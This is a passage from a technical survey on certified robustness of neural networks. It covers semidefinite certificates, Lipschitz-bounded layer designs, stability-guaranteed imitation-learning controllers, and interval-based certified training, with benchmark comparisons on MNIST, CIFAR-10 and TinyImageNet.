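2. The gradient's entry for input k is Σ_j c_j s_j W_jk, where the slope s_j is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it is inactive. The certificate lets every s_j take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input produces those slopes together.
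3. Multiplying each entry by a variable t_k between −1 and 1 removes the absolute values. The task is now to maximise Σ_jk t_k W_jk c_j s_j.
4. Writing s_j = (1 + r_j)/2 puts all the variables between −1 and 1. With v = (1, t, r), the objective is ¼vᵀMv. The matrix M has c_j W_jk in the entry for t_k and r_j, Σ_j c_j W_jk in the entry for 1 and t_k, and zeros elsewhere except for the mirror images.
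5. Replacing vvᵀ with a matrix P gives the bound

f(x) ≤ f(x̄) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩ over P ⪰ 0 with no diagonal entry above 1.

In the paper, M has the second kind of entry in the wrong place, presumably because of a misprint. It pairs the constant 1 with r instead of t. For the single unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), the printed matrix allows a rise of only ε, but the true maximum is 2ε.

The problem in step 4 resembles MAXCUT, the task of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but a 1995 semidefinite relaxation by Goemans and Williamson yields a cut with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of edges. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that achieving even a slightly better guarantee for MAXCUT is NP-hard, but this applies to worst-case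 graphs and not to trained networks.

By Grothendieck's inequality, a classical result on sums of this form, the relaxed maximum in step 5 is at most 1.79 times the maximum in step 3.

### One bound for every input

The matrix M contains the weights but not the image, so a ten-class network needs only 45 programs, one per pair of classes. For a network trained in another way, each program took about 10 minutes to solve, or 8 hours in total. Once these are solved, certifying an image requires only the network's scores for it and some arithmetic. The Shor relaxation describes the activations, which depend on the image, so it needs a new program for every image and wrong class.

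This saving is also the gradient certificate's main weakness. In the two-neuron example with a clean input of 0, the certificate bounds z₁ + z₂ by 2.41ε, the same as the Shor relaxation. If we move the clean input to x₁ = −3ε, x₂ = 0, both units are inactive throughout the box and the true maximum is 0. Interval arithmetic proves this, but the certificate still gives 2.41ε because its slopes do not depend on the input.

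### Training with top eigenvectors

Solving 45 semidefinite programs at every training step would be far too slow, so the training uses the dual. Let D be the number of rows of M, which is 1,285 for 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. Let top(A) be the largest eigenvalue of A, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Then

max ⟨M, P⟩ = min over κ of D · top(M − diag(κ)) + Σ_i max(κ_i, 0),

a special case of the eigenvalue form that SDP-FO uses. Training minimises over the network's weights and the multipliers κ together:

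Σ_n loss(x_n, y_n) + Σ_ij ω_ij [D · top(M_ij − diag(κ_ij)) + Σ max(κ_ij, 0)].

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over the training images. The second runs over pairs of classes i and j, and the weights ω_ij set how strongly to penalise each pair.

The gradient of the penalty requires only the top eigenvector of each matrix, which Lanczos iteration finds quickly. Each step picks one class at random and updates its nine pairs, so it needs nine eigenvectors. Any κ gives a valid bound, so a certificate is available throughout training. At the end of training, this certificate was almost as good as the one from solving the semidefinite programs fully. Giving more weight to pairs of classes that often determined the worst margin improved both the certificate and the network's resistance to PGD.

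The resulting MNIST network misclassifies 4.2% of clean test images, and the certificate proves that no attack with ε = 0.1 can raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised it to about 15%. Much of that gap came from looseness in the certificate, since the Shor relaxation later certified an error of at most 20% on the same network. Penalising the size of the weights worked much less well. PGD caused more than 35% error on both networks that Raghunathan and colleagues trained that way.

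Kolter and Wong developed a similar method with linear bounds at about the same time. A network of the same size trained with their method had a certified error of 26%, although PGD caused more errors on it (22%) than on the network trained with the semidefinite bound. Each method's certificate was nearly useless on the network trained with the other, as in the later MNIST comparison. The linear method also worked for deeper networks, and a four-layer convolutional network trained with it reached a certified error of 5.7%.

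### Layers that satisfy a matrix inequality by design

Another approach is to write the weights in a form that always satisfies a semidefinite condition. Most such work bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L for ℓ2 changes to the input. A change of size ε then alters the difference between two class scores by at most √2 Lε, so an image is robust at radius ε if the correct class leads every other class by more than that. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these networks and emphasises that a certificate takes only one forward pass.

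LipSDP gives a tighter Lipschitz bound than multiplying the norms of the layers, but its condition is awkward to impose during training. For a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₁ max(0, w₀x), the condition is that some λ > 0 satisfies

2λL ≥ w₁² + (λw₀)².

With fixed weights, finding the smallest L is a convex problem. In training, the weights are also unknown, and the product λw₀ makes the condition non-convex. For a fixed L, replacing this product with a single unknown, ŵ = λw₀, restores convexity, and w₀ = ŵ/λ recovers the weight. Earlier methods enforced the condition with projections or penalty terms. According to *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023), these methods become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

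Their alternative is the sandwich layer, which places the activation function σ between two matrices:

h_out = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries. If A and B are single numbers, the condition is A² + B² = 1, and the slope of the layer is at most 2|AB|, which cannot exceed 1. A standard formula, the Cayley transform, turns unconstrained matrices into a valid pair A and B. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network, and every step keeps the Lipschitz bound.

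Wang and Manchester proved that this construction covers exactly the networks that satisfy LipSDP's condition. In some of these networks, the product of the layer norms exceeds the Lipschitz bound, and methods that cap every layer norm at 1 exclude such networks. In Wang and Manchester's image-classification tests, sandwich layers had higher certified accuracy than earlier designs.

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives a residual layer from a related condition:

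h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where T is diagonal and T ⪰ WᵀW.

It is enough to set each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the same row of WᵀW, by the row-sum test that affine-image SDP-CROWN also uses. For one unit with W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1.

Accuracy remains low on harder data. On TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, a small network of these layers classified 26.6% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy fell from 19.5% at the smallest radius tested to 2.9% at the largest. Certified accuracy is lower than clean accuracy partly because the certificate uses a single Lipschitz constant, which does not reflect which units are active near the image. *SDP-CROWN* verified more images than LipSDP even on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

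### Controllers trained under a stability condition

For a controller, the property to guarantee is usually stability. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020), Yin, Seiler and colleagues train a network to copy an expert's control actions while proving that the controlled system is stable. The proof applies to a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system always reaches its target without breaking its safety limits.

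A system with one state variable shows why the guarantee is local. Suppose x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t, with the controller u = −tanh(x). The global sector bound on tanh cannot prove stability because it allows u = 0, which would make the state grow by half at every step. If x lies between −1.5 and 1.5, tanh(x)/x is at least 0.60. The next state is then between 0.5 and 0.9 times the current one, so the system approaches 0. The true region of attraction extends to about 1.9 on either side of 0.

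For a general linear system, the method is to find a Lyapunov function xᵀPx that decreases at every step. The set where xᵀPx ≤ 1 is then a proven region of attraction. Finding P is a semidefinite program if the controller is fixed, but becomes non-convex if the controller's weights are also unknown. Yin and colleagues first rescale the activation functions so that each lies in the sector [−1, 1]. A change of variables then gives a convex matrix condition on new unknowns Q and R, plus the equation ÑQ = R, where Ñ contains the rescaled weights.

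The training algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), repeats three steps:

1. Update the weights by gradient descent on the imitation error plus a penalty for violating ÑQ = R.
2. Hold the weights fixed and solve a semidefinite program for Q and R that also rewards a large region of attraction.
3. Adjust the multipliers on the equation according to the remaining violation.

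*On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) notes that every step is convex for a linear controller, but that for a neural one, gradient descent can solve the first step only approximately. Stability is therefore not guaranteed while the equation is violated. After training, a semidefinite program with the weights fixed can check the controller.

The method worked in simulations of an inverted pendulum, an aircraft's longitudinal motion and a car's lateral motion. In one example, the trained controller had better local stability than the imperfect expert it copied. The method is restricted to networks with no constant terms, which ensures that they output zero at the target. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses the same kind of training for controllers that stabilise the frequency of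 small local power grids.

### Why most certified training uses intervals

Interval arithmetic, the loosest bound, is the most common choice for training image classifiers to be robust in ℓ∞, partly because it is fast. Another reason is that training on tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Earlier work attributes this to discontinuities in the training loss. CROWN, for example, switches a unit's lower line from z ≥ 0 to z ≥ a when its activation bounds cross a threshold, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Interval bounds change continuously, and training on them also produces networks on which they are fairly tight.

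Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces clean accuracy. Current methods therefore combine the interval loss with an adversarial one and verify the trained network with branch and bound. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also trains the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher network. The table compares it with pure interval training and with SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLUs whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. All figures are percentages.

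| Data and ε | Intervals only: clean | Intervals only: verified | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: verified | SortNet: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 | 56.0 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 | 18.2 |

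The 2018 gradient certificate verified 65% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, compared with 98.5% for AD-CERT, though AD-CERT uses a seven-layer convolutional network. Results on larger datasets are much weaker. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) reports 14.1% verified accuracy on ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. De Palma averaged this figure and the main CIFAR-10 results over six repetitions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's lead over other ReLU methods is no larger than the uncertainty, which is about half a percentage point.

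Making a network easy to verify still lowers its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher classified 88.7% of clean images correctly, more than nine points above the network trained for verification. However, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

None of the training methods in these two comparisons uses the multi-layer semidefinite relaxation. At the 25 minutes per image reported in 2018, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost three years on a four-core machine. Using the dual avoids solving the relaxation exactly, but the best multipliers differ from image to image, whereas the gradient certificate shares one set per pair of classes across the whole dataset. A bound like SDP-CROWN's looks more practical for training, since it needs no semidefinite solver and can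 be differentiated with respect to the weights. However, a tighter bound may not train a better network, since among linear relaxations the tighter bound produced the worse one.
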